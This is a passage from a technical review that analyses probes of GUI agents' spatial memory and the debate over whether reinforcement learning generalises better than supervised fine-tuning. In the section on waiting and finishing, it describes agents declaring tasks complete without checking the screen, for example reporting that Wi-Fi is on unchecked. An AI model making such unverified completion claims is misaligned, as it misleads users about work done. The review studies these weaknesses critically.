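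| Agent | AndroidControl | AITZ | GUI-Odyssey | GUI-Act (phone) | OmniAct (web, single steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 71.8% (22%) | 57.7% (2%) | 50.7% (0%) | 12.2% (0%) | 73.3% |
| UI-TARS-72B-SFT | 73.7% (23%) | 63.7% (6%) | 56.7% (0%) | 46.0% (1%) | 78.1% |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 45.4% (2%) | 51.4% (1%) | 58.6% (0%) | 35.6% (0%) | 79.2% |
| OS-Genesis-8B | 22.7% (0%) | 9.7% (0%) | 4.0% (0%) | 1.5% (0%) | 0.0% |
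| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 61.9% (18%) | 72.3% (16%) | 67.8% (1%) | 58.2% (8%) | 43.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 56.9% (9%) | 56.7% (2%) | 61.9% (2%) | 41.1% (1%) | 70.4% |

Cheng and colleagues take the drops on long tasks and other platforms as a sign that agents remain tied to their training data. The near-zero task success on GUI-Odyssey is weak evidence for this because its tasks are long, averaging 15.4 screens against 6.5 in AndroidControl. If steps were independent, an agent that gets 67.8% of them right would complete a 15-step task only about 0.3% of the time. OS-Atlas, AgentCPM-GUI and GUI-Owl also got a higher share of single steps right on GUI-Odyssey than on AndroidControl.

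The comparison between platforms is better evidence. *AgentCPM-GUI* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose interface data came from Android phones. That agent has by far the best score on GUI-Act's phone tasks but gets only 43.9% of OmniAct's web clicks right. OS-Atlas, which learned from 2.3 million screens on several platforms, gets 79.2% right. So accuracy follows what the training data covered, although this doesn't show that the agents memorised particular screens.

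Some of the worst scores may have a simpler cause. OS-Genesis-8B chose the right type of action in only 0.69% of cases on OmniAct's desktop set, even though every recorded action there is a click. A problem with the output format would explain that better than difficulty reading desktop screens. UI-TARS-7B-SFT also did surprisingly badly on GUI-Act's phone steps, getting 12.2% right while the 2-billion-parameter version got 42.8%.

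Agents still had trouble with unfamiliar screens in 2026. *Running the Gauntlet*, which tests agents outside familiar environments, reports that people without special expertise succeed on over 80% of its tasks and that current agents fall well short of that rate.

### What the probes change and measure

The probes measure the drop in accuracy $\Delta_P$ after a change $P$ to the screen $s$, with the goal $g$ held fixed. Unless they note otherwise, Cheng and colleagues used only steps that the agent had got right on the unaltered input, and they supplied the step instruction. Accuracy before the change is then 1, so the drop reduces to:

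$$\Delta_P = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Acc}(\pi(P(s), g))\right]$$

A drop of 7.4 points therefore means that the agent still gave the original answer on 92.6% of the steps.

Three of the changes affect the image. Masking puts a black block of 50 pixels over the target. Editing erases the target and fills the gap from the neighbouring pixels, so the screen looks as if the button had never been there. Zooming crops the screen to the quarter that contains the target and enlarges it to full size. Cheng and colleagues take a small drop in performance after masking or editing as a sign of memory. They take a small drop after zooming as a sign of reasoning, because the agent finds the button in a new place.

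They add two measures. Visual memory consistency (VMC) is the share of clicks that land near the original one:

$$\text{VMC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\lVert p_i^C - p_i^O \rVert_2 \le \gamma\right)$$

Here $p_i^O$ is the agent's click on the original screen $i$, and $p_i^C$ is its click on the changed screen. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two clicks are within $\gamma = 50$ pixels of each other and 0 otherwise.

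The reflection score is the share of steps on which the agent responds to the change by pressing back or home, waiting, or declaring the task complete. It excludes other reasonable responses, such as scrolling to look for the missing button. UI-TARS-1.5-7B switched to another type of action on 25.6% of the masked screens, but its reflection score was only 4.04%, so the score did not count most of these switches.

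### Two agents on the same probes

OS-Genesis-8B and GUI-Owl-7B are near the two extremes. When a black block covers the button, OS-Genesis-8B still gets about 926 of 1,000 steps right that it got right before. It almost never tries a different type of action, and 98.8% of its clicks land within 50 pixels of the original.

With zoomed screens, it gets only 38 of the 1,000 right. Some geometry explains why. Give each position two coordinates from 0 to 1, and let $c$ be the corner of the screen that belongs to the target's quarter. A target at $t$ then moves to

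$$t' = c + 2(t - c) = 2t - c.$$

A button at (0.7, 0.6) is in the bottom right quarter, so $c$ is (1, 1) and the button moves to (0.4, 0.2). Any target moves by its original distance from the corner. Since Cheng and colleagues accept clicks within 14% of the correct position, a repeated click is still correct only if the button started within that distance of the corner. OS-Genesis-8B left 95.6% of its clicks where they had been, so it failed almost every time.

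GUI-Owl-7B gets about 565 of 1,000 masked steps right. On 153 of the others it chooses a different type of action, usually going back, waiting or stopping, and on roughly 282 it clicks somewhere else. With zoomed screens, it gets 611 of 1,000 right. Only 0.36% of its clicks stay where they were before the zoom, so it uses the picture to decide where to click. It still gets the other 389 steps wrong, even though their targets are visible and larger than before.

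These are the results for all 11 agents. "Same place" is the VMC. The reasoning column refers to how the agents ran in the probes, where the SFT and DPO versions of UI-TARS output an action directly.

| Agent | Training | Written reasoning | Drop, masked | Drop, erased | Drop, zoomed | Same place, masked | Same place, zoomed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Genesis-7B | SFT | No | 7.3 | 13.7 | 98.8 | 94.4% | 86.0% |
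| OS-Genesis-8B | SFT | No | 7.4 | 7.7 | 96.2 | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Aguvis-7B | SFT | Yes | 13.3 | 1.8 | 47.0 | 99.5% | 0.65% |
| OdysseyAgent-7B | SFT | No | 37.9 | 33.8 | 62.0 | 57.6% | 5.69% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | SFT | No | 34.0 | 33.8 | 36.5 | 69.7% | 1.43% |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | SFT | No | 44.8 | 42.6 | 40.5 | 45.3% | 0.72% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | SFT, DPO | No | 35.6 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 56.3% | 1.13% |
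| GUI-R1-7B | RL | Yes | 15.6 | 37.0 | 44.6 | 79.5% | 0.40% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | SFT, RL | Yes | 44.9 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 60.6% | 0.77% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | SFT, RL | Yes | 49.8 | 36.4 | 42.9 | 46.0% | 1.31% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | SFT, RL | Yes | 43.5 | 41.0 | 38.9 | 49.0% | 0.36% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that current agents rely heavily on spatial memory, but the last column limits that conclusion. On zoomed screens, all the agents except the two OS-Genesis models left at most 5.69% of their clicks in the original place and found the target 38–64% of the time. An agent that merely replayed coordinates could not do that. The results better fit agents that look for the button when it is there but often click where it used to be when it is missing.

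The Aguvis-7B row is odd. On masked screens, the agent placed 99.5% of its clicks within 50 pixels of clicks that had counted as correct, yet it got 13.3% of those steps wrong. That could only happen if many of its original clicks were at the very edge of the tolerance, or if the two measures cover different steps.

### What a hidden button leaves visible

A click where a button used to be can be a sensible guess from the layout, as with the blank space beside a visible "Cancel" button. A black block makes the guess easier because it marks the spot. If the instruction is "tap Display" and the block covers one label in a list of settings where all the others are readable, a careful person would tap the block.

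The black block appears to attract GUI-R1-7B's clicks. Its accuracy fell by 15.6 points when the block covered the target but by 37.0 when the target was erased without a trace. AgentCPM-GUI and UI-TARS-1.5 showed the opposite pattern, repeating their original answer less often under the block than after the erasure. They may treat a black block as a sign that something is wrong but overlook a clean gap. Because the agents react so differently, a single masking score can't measure memory in the same way for all of them.

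A 50-pixel mask covers about 5% of the width of a phone screen 1,080 pixels wide. It could hide a small icon, but much of a wide "Confirm" button would still be visible, perhaps including part of the label. Some of the repeated clicks could therefore come from agents correctly recognizing a partly covered button.

Cheng and colleagues don't report two comparisons that would have helped explain the drop in accuracy. Placing the same black block over an irrelevant part of the screen would show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar pictures. Testing people on the masked screens, as was done with the five-legged animals, would show how often a sensible guess lands on the original spot.

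In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues took away both the screen and the step instruction from UI-TARS-7B-SFT, so it could not make sensible guesses from the layout. It still chose the right type of action on 39.7% of the steps and got 15.1% completely right. Since these steps call for a click on a target, about 38% of its clicks were in the right place. The tolerance of 14% in every direction covers about 6% of the screen, so random clicks would rarely do as well. The agent must have learned something about where things usually are, though the overall goal and the record of earlier actions may have helped.

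Even so, the same agent did far better with a masked screen. It got 53.8% of steps right with the screen but no step instruction, and 66.0% in the main masking test, where it had both. Cheng and colleagues attribute the large gain from the screen to "global visual memory", meaning that the whole layout triggers a remembered position. But inferring the position from the visible layout would produce the same gain.

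Their attention maps are also inconclusive. In one masked example, UI-TARS-7B-SFT and UI-TARS-7B-DPO attended to the covered region and clicked there, while GUI-R1 went to the search box and UI-TARS-1.5 to the app's details page. Cheng and colleagues interpret the first two agents' attention as memory, but those agents could have attended to the mask simply because a black rectangle stands out on a light screen.

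### Zoomed screens and the special case of OS-Genesis

The zoom probe avoids the problem of sensible guesses because the target is in full view. But a failure may come from the unfamiliar picture, since phones don't normally show a quarter of a screen at double size without the title bar or menu. The agent also has to give coordinates in the enlarged frame, so it can't rely on positions it learned in training or on useful knowledge of layout that it could otherwise combine with what it sees.

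Zooming in can also help agents. *Visual Test-time Scaling for GUI Agent Grounding* (Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2025) reports that zooming in on relevant regions improved results for UI-TARS-72B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B by more than 28% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding benchmark, and by more than 24% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks. *BAMI* (2026) narrows the search through a series of crops and reports more precise clicks on small targets. Both methods zoom in where too little visible detail limits the agent, whereas Cheng and colleagues enlarged targets that the agent had already found. In their test, the agents other than OS-Genesis and OdysseyAgent dropped by 36–57 points, which suggests that they depend on the familiar full-screen view but doesn't show that memory is the reason.

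The two OS-Genesis models seem to be the clearest cases of memorised coordinates, but they may instead be using element positions supplied as text. In *OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), the agents receive a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which is a text list of the elements on the screen. The prompt on OS-Copilot's *OS-Genesis* model page has a field for this list. According to *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024), each entry in AndroidControl's accessibility trees can include an element's text and its boundaries on the screen.

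If Cheng and colleagues supplied this list, a black block over a button in the screenshot would have left the button's name and position in the text. Zooming would have changed the picture but not the listed coordinates, so an agent that relied on the list would have kept clicking in the old place. Both extreme results would then occur even if the agent had memorised no positions.

Cheng and colleagues used the developers' official prompts but don't specify whether they filled in the list. Two things suggest that they left it empty. They followed the evaluation method of Zhang and colleagues, whose prompt for OS-Genesis appears to leave the field empty. They also measured a step success of 55.4% for OS-Genesis-7B on AndroidControl with step instructions, well below the 74.2% that Zhang and colleagues report. But the two papers' scores also differ for other agents: 78.0% against 89.4% for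 Aguvis, and 85.8% against 90.2% for AgentCPM-GUI. If the list was missing, OS-Genesis lacked an input that it had always had in training. Either way, it is a poor stand-in for agents that work from screenshots alone.

The agents are even harder to compare because the probes cover only steps that each agent first got right, so each faced a different set. With step instructions, OS-Genesis-8B got only 44.6% of AndroidControl's steps right, while UI-TARS-7B-SFT got 89.6% right. The weaker agent's set probably contains a larger share of buttons in their usual places, which an agent can hit without looking closely. This may partly explain its small drop after masking.

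### A missing word and a false instruction

Cheng and colleagues also changed the text of the step instructions. They used steps that require the agent to type something or open an app, where both the action and the exact text must match the recording. One probe replaced the first word of the instruction, usually the verb, with empty brackets, so "Type basmati rice in the search bar" would lose the word "Type". The other replaced the whole instruction with "Click the Amazon APP".

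| Agent | Drop in step success, first word missing | Drop in step success, false instruction | Drop in action-type accuracy, false instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguvis-7B | 5.2 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 14.8 | 20.1 | 9.5 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 16.8 | 33.2 | 20.9 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 18.8 | 63.3 | 50.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 34.4 | 41.6 | 19.7 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 34.8 | 76.0 | 70.4 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 40.8 | 76.1 | 70.4 |
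| OS-Genesis-7B | 57.1 | 85.4 | 67.7 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 57.7 | 97.7 | 70.1 |

The missing verb rarely led agents to choose the wrong type of action, and only OS-Genesis-7B lost more than 5.4 points on action type. Instead, the agents got the text wrong. GUI-Owl-7B nearly always chose to type or open an app when it should have, but it gave the wrong text or app name on more than half of those steps.

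This is good evidence of brittleness, because the instruction still contains the words to type and a person could easily supply the verb. The exact-match rule may exaggerate the brittleness, since it counts an extra word or a stray bracket as a complete failure. Cheng and colleagues report that Aguvis-7B still got 94.8% of the steps right without the verb, yet they conclude that no agent can reliably infer what to enter when it is missing.

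Agent-ScanKit's interpretation of the false instruction is less convincing. It treats a large drop as a good sign, because the agent follows its instructions, and a small drop as dependence on visual memory. But Aguvis-7B produced the exact original text or app name 93.4% of the time. An empty search box doesn't contain the words to type, so the agent can't have got them from a memory of the screen. They most likely came from the user's overall goal. One AndroidControl goal is to open Amazon, search for a brand of basmati rice and add 5 kilograms to the cart. An agent that ignores a stray instruction halfway through and types the name of the rice is arguably doing what the user wants.

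A large drop can also be a weakness, because an agent that obeys any instruction in its prompt, regardless of the goal, is easy to mislead. GUI-Owl-7B abandoned the right action on 97.7% of the steps when its prompt included one false sentence.

### Waiting, going back and finishing with half the input

The last set of probes covers actions that don't need a position: scrolling, waiting, pressing back or home, and declaring the task complete. Cheng and colleagues gave the agent either a usable screen or a usable instruction, but not both. They call it a visual shortcut if the agent still chose the right action from the screen, and an action shortcut if it did so from the instruction. The table lists the screen-only number first and the instruction-only number second. Higher numbers mean stronger reliance on that input.

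| Agent | Wait | Press back or home | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguvis-7B | 87.5 / 96.8 | 99.6 / 94.8 | 89.2 / 0.13 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 68.1 / 99.2 | 11.9 / 85.2 | 49.7 / 98.5 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 82.6 / 99.3 | 5.43 / 95.2 | 64.8 / 94.8 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 76.3 / 0.00 | 1.83 / 2.23 | 75.6 / 74.3 |

The high numbers for the instruction alone aren't surprising for waiting and going back. If the step instruction is "go back", an agent that presses back without examining the screen is following the instruction, so "memorised shortcut" is a loose description of what it does.

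Declaring a task complete without checking the screen is a more serious problem. UI-TARS-7B-SFT declared tasks complete at the right point 98.5% of the time without a usable screen. These declarations were correct because the earlier steps in the recorded tasks had all gone well. On a live phone, an earlier click may have missed, and an agent with this habit could report that Wi-Fi is on without checking the switch.

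The results for Aguvis-7B raise a doubt about the method. In a test meant to show it only the screen, it chose correctly between waiting, going back and finishing at least about 90% of the time. A screenshot rarely shows that the user wants to go back, so the prompt may still have contained other clues, such as the overall goal or the earlier actions.

GUI-Owl-7B shows the opposite pattern: it almost never presses back or home correctly when given only the screen or only the instruction. Cheng and colleagues believe that it combines the two inputs, and they credit its redesigned reasoning and RL training for this. An agent that combines its inputs would fail when one is missing, but so would an agent that is easily disrupted by damaged input.

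### Do reinforcement learning and written reasoning weaken the habit?

Cheng and colleagues claim that RL agents rely less on memorised positions than SFT agents, especially if the RL agents also write out their reasoning. They single out AgentCPM-GUI and GUI-Owl. Masking lowered AgentCPM-GUI's accuracy by 49.8 points and GUI-Owl's by 43.5, and fewer than half of their clicks stayed in the same place. Both were much more likely than other agents to go back, wait or stop.

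The other agents' results weaken the claim. GUI-R1-7B was trained with RL and writes reasoning, but it lost only 15.6 points under the mask and repeated 79.5% of its clicks. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B was not trained with RL and doesn't write reasoning, yet its drops of 44.8, 42.6 and 40.5 points are very close to GUI-Owl's. The four RL agents that write reasoning lost an average of 38.5 points under the mask, compared with 24.1 for the six SFT agents. But that gap comes entirely from Aguvis and the two OS-Genesis models, as the other three SFT agents lost an average of 38.9 points.

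Aguvis writes out its reasoning but had no RL, and it repeated 99.5% of its clicks under the mask, more than any other agent. Written reasoning alone therefore doesn't prevent the habit. In the examples that Cheng and colleagues show, GUI-Owl's reasoning was inconsistent. It tapped the target when a black mask covered it, but explored the screen when the target had been erased. They attribute this to the model producing its reasoning mechanically.

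The reflection scores separate the agents better than the drops do. Going back or stopping makes sense when the button is hidden, but it is a mistake on a zoomed screen, where the button is in view. Cheng and colleagues call this mistake over-reflection.

| Agent | Reflection, masked | Reflection, erased | Reflection, zoomed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 5.48% | 5.12% | 8.66% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 1.74% | 4.04% | 9.43% |
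| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 8.55% | 7.52% | 12.3% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 3.72% | 8.66% | 4.00% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 4.04% | 2.55% | 2.06% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 18.2% | 12.6% | 13.7% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 13.7% | 12.2% | 7.23% |

OS-Atlas and the two UI-TARS-7B agents without written reasoning gave up (went back, waited or stopped) more often when the button was visible than when it was missing. AgentCPM-GUI gave up often in all three cases, and slightly more often on zoomed screens than on erased buttons. GUI-Owl is the best evidence for the claim, since it gave up nearly twice as often when the button was missing as when it was visible. GUI-R1 distinguishes an erased button from a zoomed one but not from a masked one. These effects are still small, and even GUI-Owl gave up on fewer than one in seven screens with a hidden button.

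These results can't isolate the effect of RL because the agents also differ in base model, training data and available actions. GUI-R1, UI-TARS-1.5 and GUI-Owl start from Qwen2.5-VL, and AgentCPM-GUI starts from MiniCPM-V, while the SFT agents use older models such as Qwen2-VL and InternVL2. AgentCPM-GUI can also report that a task is impossible or that it needs feedback, which may make it more likely to stop when something is wrong.

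UI-TARS-7B-SFT and UI-TARS-7B-DPO are the most closely matched pair. They share a base model and differ mainly in the DPO stage. Their drops are almost the same: 34.0 and 35.6 points for masking, 33.8 and 31.8 for erasure, and 36.5 and 37.5 for zooming. Fewer of the DPO version's clicks stayed in place under the mask (56.3% against 69.7%), but after erasure the figure was near 61% for both. DPO therefore made little difference to positional habits, though the DPO version did better when a verb was missing. Comparing the two models doesn't test the claim about RL with written reasoning, because DPO doesn't require the model to make attempts during training and neither version wrote reasoning in these probes.

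Cheng and colleagues also report that SFT models are better than their RL counterparts at completing tasks, contrary to the common view that RL helps agents generalise. Their advantage depends on the setting. The table gives task success for the UI-TARS pairs, first with only the goal and then with step instructions.

| Model size | Training | AndroidControl | AITZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | SFT | 22% / 55% | 2% / 28% |
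| 7 billion | SFT, DPO | 22% / 45% | 2% / 32% |
| 72 billion | SFT | 23% / 55% | 6% / 35% |
| 72 billion | SFT, DPO | 24% / 49% | 5% / 26% |

The SFT versions clearly lead the RL versions on AndroidControl when the instructions spell out each step. When the agent must work out the steps itself, which is where generalisation should matter more, the two are practically tied. Across all the agents, AgentCPM-GUI, an RL agent that writes reasoning, has the best result on AITZ when given only the goal, with 16% against 6% for the best SFT agent. However, AITZ was part of its training data, so this isn't a test on unfamiliar tasks.

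Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing their agent, AgentCPM-GUI, before and after GRPO, with the same base model and earlier training. Step success rose from 61.1% to 76.4% on AITZ, from 66.7% to 75.0% on GUI-Odyssey, and from 83.1% to 90.2% on AndroidControl with step instructions. It barely changed on AndroidControl with only the goal (69.5% to 69.2%) or on their own benchmark of Chinese apps (91.5% to 91.3%). They suggest that imitation was already enough on these two because the training sets were large and varied.

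RL thus made this agent more accurate on some benchmarks, all related to its training data. These gains don't show whether RL also made the agent less dependent on remembered positions, because the reward is the same for any click inside the target's box, however the agent arrived at it. Masking and zooming the same screens for the agent with and without RL training would test this directly, but Cheng and colleagues probed only the RL-trained version.

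## Card games and street navigation: reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared imitation with reward directly in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open VLM from 2024, by each method on a card game and on street navigation, then changed the rules of the tasks. After a first round of SFT, they continued from the same saved copy with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation.

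### Two tasks whose rules change

In the card game GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards, either as text or as an image. It has to write a formula that uses each card's number exactly once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt gives the face-card values both times.

Suppose the cards are an ace, a 3, a king and a 6. Under the training rule, one solution is

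$$10 \times 3 - 6 \times 1 = 24.$$

Under the test rule the king is worth 13, and the same formula would give 33. A correct answer is now

$$(13 - 1) \times 6 \div 3 = 24.$$

A model that has memorised "king = 10" will offer the first formula in both cases. But a model can also fail because the arithmetic is new. Every test hand contains at least one picture card and so requires numbers above 10, which never came up in training.

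V-IRL is a navigation task built from real street views. The model follows written directions, such as "turn right at the intersection and walk until the café is on your right". At each point it outputs a turn, a step forward or a stop. In training it names turns by compass direction, such as "north" or "southeast", but in the test it must use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". The text version describes the surroundings, while the image version shows four street views and the model must spot the landmarks itself.

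Chu and colleagues also changed the pictures while keeping the rules fixed. For the card game, they trained on spades and clubs and tested on hearts and diamonds. For navigation, they trained on routes in New York and tested on 18 routes in nine cities around the world.

### Rewards and second attempts

The RL method was proximal policy optimization (PPO). Like GRPO, PPO makes outputs more probable if they earn more reward than expected, but it estimates the expected reward with a second trained network instead of a group average.

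A program called the verifier checks each answer, assigns a reward and returns a short message, for example that the formula is incorrect. The model can then try again. Its input at attempt $t$ contains everything so far:

$$v_t^{\text{in}} = \left[v_0^{\text{in}},\; v_0^{\text{out}},\; v_0^{\text{ver}},\; \dots,\; v_{t-1}^{\text{out}},\; v_{t-1}^{\text{ver}}\right]$$

Here $v_0^{\text{in}}$ is the original prompt, $v_k^{\text{out}}$ is the model's answer at attempt $k$, and $v_k^{\text{ver}}$ is the verifier's message about it. The model gets up to five attempts at a hand of cards and two at each decision on a route.

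In the card game, a correct formula earns 5 points. A valid formula with the right numbers but the wrong total loses 1 point, one with a number that isn't on the cards loses 2, and any other invalid formula loses 3. In navigation, a correct action earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The model also loses 1 point for running out of attempts in either task, and 1.5 points for misidentifying the cards in an image or missing a landmark.

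The SFT copy learned from single prompts paired with expert answers, without any failed attempts or verifier messages.

### Results under new rules and new images

The table gives the results on the altered versions. "Start" is the copy from which both kinds of training continued.

| Altered test | Measure | Start | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | Hands solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
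| Card values, image | Hands solved | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Turn names, text | Steps correct | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Turn names, image | Steps correct | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red suits, image | Hands solved | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities, image | Routes completed | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

In all six tests, RL improved on the starting point and SFT fell below it. Chu and colleagues' curves for the unaltered tasks show SFT performing comparably to RL except in the image version of the card game, where they tried ten more SFT runs with other settings and none exceeded about 30%. SFT's poor result on the altered image cards is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, because the model had not learned the original task well either.

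RL improved performance on the card rules only slightly. The RL-trained copy solved 3 to 3.5 more hands per hundred than the starting copy and still failed about 85% of hands. In the paper's printed prompt for the new rule, the picture cards are worth 11, 12 and 13 in the task description but 10 in the output format. If the experiments used this wording, the contradiction would have hindered both copies.

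The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% in text navigation could come from a single habit rather than the loss of the whole skill. The sample routes begin with a turn, and a run ends when the model fails twice at the same decision. A model that still answers "east" would fail at the first turn and never reach the forward steps, which have the same name under both rules.

Per-step scores also make the task look easier than it is. In the image version with new turn names, neither trained copy completed more than 1% of whole routes. RL's 77.8% in new cities does count whole routes, but there were only 18. RL completed 14 of them, compared with 3 for the starting copy and 2 for SFT. RL's lead is too large to be luck, but SFT's decline of one route could be.

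RL also made the model better at identifying the cards in the image, while SFT made it worse. The reward included a penalty for misidentified cards, so it trained recognition directly, although Chu and colleagues present the improvement as a by-product of rewarding outcomes. A GUI agent rewarded only for finishing a task would not get this direct training in recognition.

### Why reward might generalise better, and what it needed

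Both copies saw only one rule in training, and "king = 10" earns full marks under either method. The advantage of RL must therefore come from how it changes the model. The two updates move the parameters $\theta$ in these directions:

$$\text{SFT: } \mathbb{E}_{(x, y^*)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\right] \qquad \text{RL: } \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\hat{A}(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

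Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^*$ the expert's answer, $y$ the model's own answer and $\hat{A}$ its advantage. SFT pulls the model towards the expert's formula even if the model would have solved the hand another way. RL only makes the model's own answers more or less likely. If the starting copy often takes the king's value from the prompt, some of its correct answers will rely on that, and RL will reinforce them. This would explain why RL preserves an ability the model already has, but it gives little reason to expect RL to create one.

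RL's gain also depended on how many attempts the model was allowed. When Chu and colleagues varied this number in the text card game, RL's gain over the starting copy under the new rule was 0.48 points with one attempt, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten.

RL also depended on the earlier SFT. Without it, every RL run on the text card game failed, because the base model wrote long, rambling answers from which the verifier could not extract a formula. Too much SFT was harmful as well. RL did not restore the lost ability in a navigation model that got less than 1% of steps right under the new turn names. That is unsurprising, since RL trained the model only on compass directions, where its habit of answering with them earned full reward.

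Chu and colleagues added failed attempts and verifier messages to the SFT data, so that the examples resembled what the RL copy had seen. Performance under the new rule still declined, and they concluded that SFT itself, rather than the data, causes memorisation. However, the added examples still contained only one rule for the picture cards.

### The reply: vary the prompts and show the working

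Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that the fixed prompt caused most of the failure. If the sentence about picture cards never changes, a model can lower its loss without using that sentence. They tested this with two text-only models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a text version of the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

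In Sokoban, the models trained on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". After SFT on answers alone, Qwen solved 98% of the familiar puzzles and Llama 92%. When the prompt renamed the commands with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols, both scored 0%. The researchers then tested the models in a "fake" environment, where the prompt gave new names but the program accepted only the old ones. Qwen solved 93% of the puzzles and Llama 90%. The models could still solve the puzzles but used the old command names regardless of the prompt. Of the evidence in the dispute, this most clearly demonstrates a memorised pattern, because it shows what the models did instead of following the instruction. In the card game, the fake test gave the same result for Llama but not for Qwen.

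To remedy this, Lin and colleagues gave each Sokoban example four random words as commands and explained them in the prompt. With no other change to the method, success with unseen command names rose from 0% to between 84% and 92%, and success in the fake environment fell to 0%.

For the card game, the researchers varied the values of the picture cards in training. Separately, they replaced the answer-only examples with chain-of-thought (CoT) examples, which show the working. Each table cell gives the percentage of hands Qwen solved, followed by the percentage Llama solved.

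| Training | Familiar rule | Picture cards = 7 | Picture cards = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 61 / 71 | 25 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| SFT, varied rules | 78 / 82 | 70 / 72 | 7 / 6 | 1 / 0 |
| SFT, CoT | 95 / 96 | 90 / 93 | 86 / 86 | 26 / 18 |
| SFT, varied rules and CoT | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 | 29 / 23 |
| RL after brief SFT on CoT | 93 / 92 | 87 / 83 | 80 / 76 | 22 / 37 |

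The models learned from varied rules to use a new value such as 7, but they still solved only 6–7% of hands with 11, 12 and 13, the values in Chu and colleagues' test. Those hands also required calculating with larger numbers, which the models learned to do when trained on the worked examples. So the original test probably combined two failures, ignoring the stated rule and struggling with unfamiliar sums, and only the first is memorisation of the rule.

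Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on chain-of-thought (CoT) examples alone was not always enough. In Sokoban with renamed commands, models trained this way scored between 21% and 80%, depending on the model and the command names. Adding varied prompts raised the scores to at least 95%.

The reply also has weaknesses. Lin and colleagues obtained their CoT examples from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with RL on each task, keeping only its correct answers. Their SFT models therefore imitated the output of an RL-trained model. The results show that imitation can pass on a general method, but not that a developer could have skipped RL. The RL baseline was also weak in places. Llama, for example, solved only 43% of the familiar Sokoban puzzles after RL. The researchers also report the checkpoint with the best average across the tests for every method, which inflates the scores.

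### Which side later evidence favours

Experiments on images support a milder version of both claims. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to classify pictures and to locate objects from descriptions, then tested the models on different kinds of images and descriptions. GRPO beat ordinary SFT on these unfamiliar sets by 1.81 points on average for the smaller model and 1.86 for the larger.

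Lu and colleagues' explanation is that GRPO filters its own training data. It learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward, so it skips the easiest and hardest examples. SFT uses every example, and the hard ones change the model most. To test this, they had the starting model answer each training question eight times and removed the questions it never got right. SFT on the remaining data beat GRPO on the unfamiliar sets by 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.6 for the larger.

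Most of these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. When the researchers updated all the parameters, as Chu and colleagues had done, GRPO's lead over ordinary SFT on artistic pictures of the objects grew to 15.6 and 18.3 points. Filtered SFT, which here also excluded the easiest questions, again matched GRPO for the larger model but not for the smaller one. The original contrast may therefore depend a good deal on how much SFT could change the model.

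*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that performance on unfamiliar tasks falls at first during SFT on long worked examples, then recovers and exceeds the base model's, so stopping training early can make SFT look worse than it is. The recovery also depends on good data and a capable enough base model.

The later evidence favours Lin and colleagues on the main point, that SFT does not inevitably make models memorise their training data. RL still has an advantage over SFT on narrow, unfiltered data, which is what many developers have. None of these experiments involved training an agent in real software.

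### Training an agent in live software

Recorded demonstrations show one version of an interface, but Hu and colleagues point out that updates and redesigns keep changing it. An agent that trains by operating the software encounters the results of its own errors and can learn to recover from them.

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, trained UI-TARS-7B-SFT this way. It is the agent that Cheng and colleagues had probed with masked and zoomed screens. The training ran in emulated Android phones, 16 at a time:

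1. The system sets up a task from AndroidWorld, such as adding a contact with a given name and number.
2. The agent makes eight separate attempts. At each step it gets the current screenshot and its full history, then writes a thought and an action. An attempt ends after at most 20 steps.
3. AndroidWorld's code checks the final state of the phone and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
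4. GRPO compares the eight rewards and updates the model.

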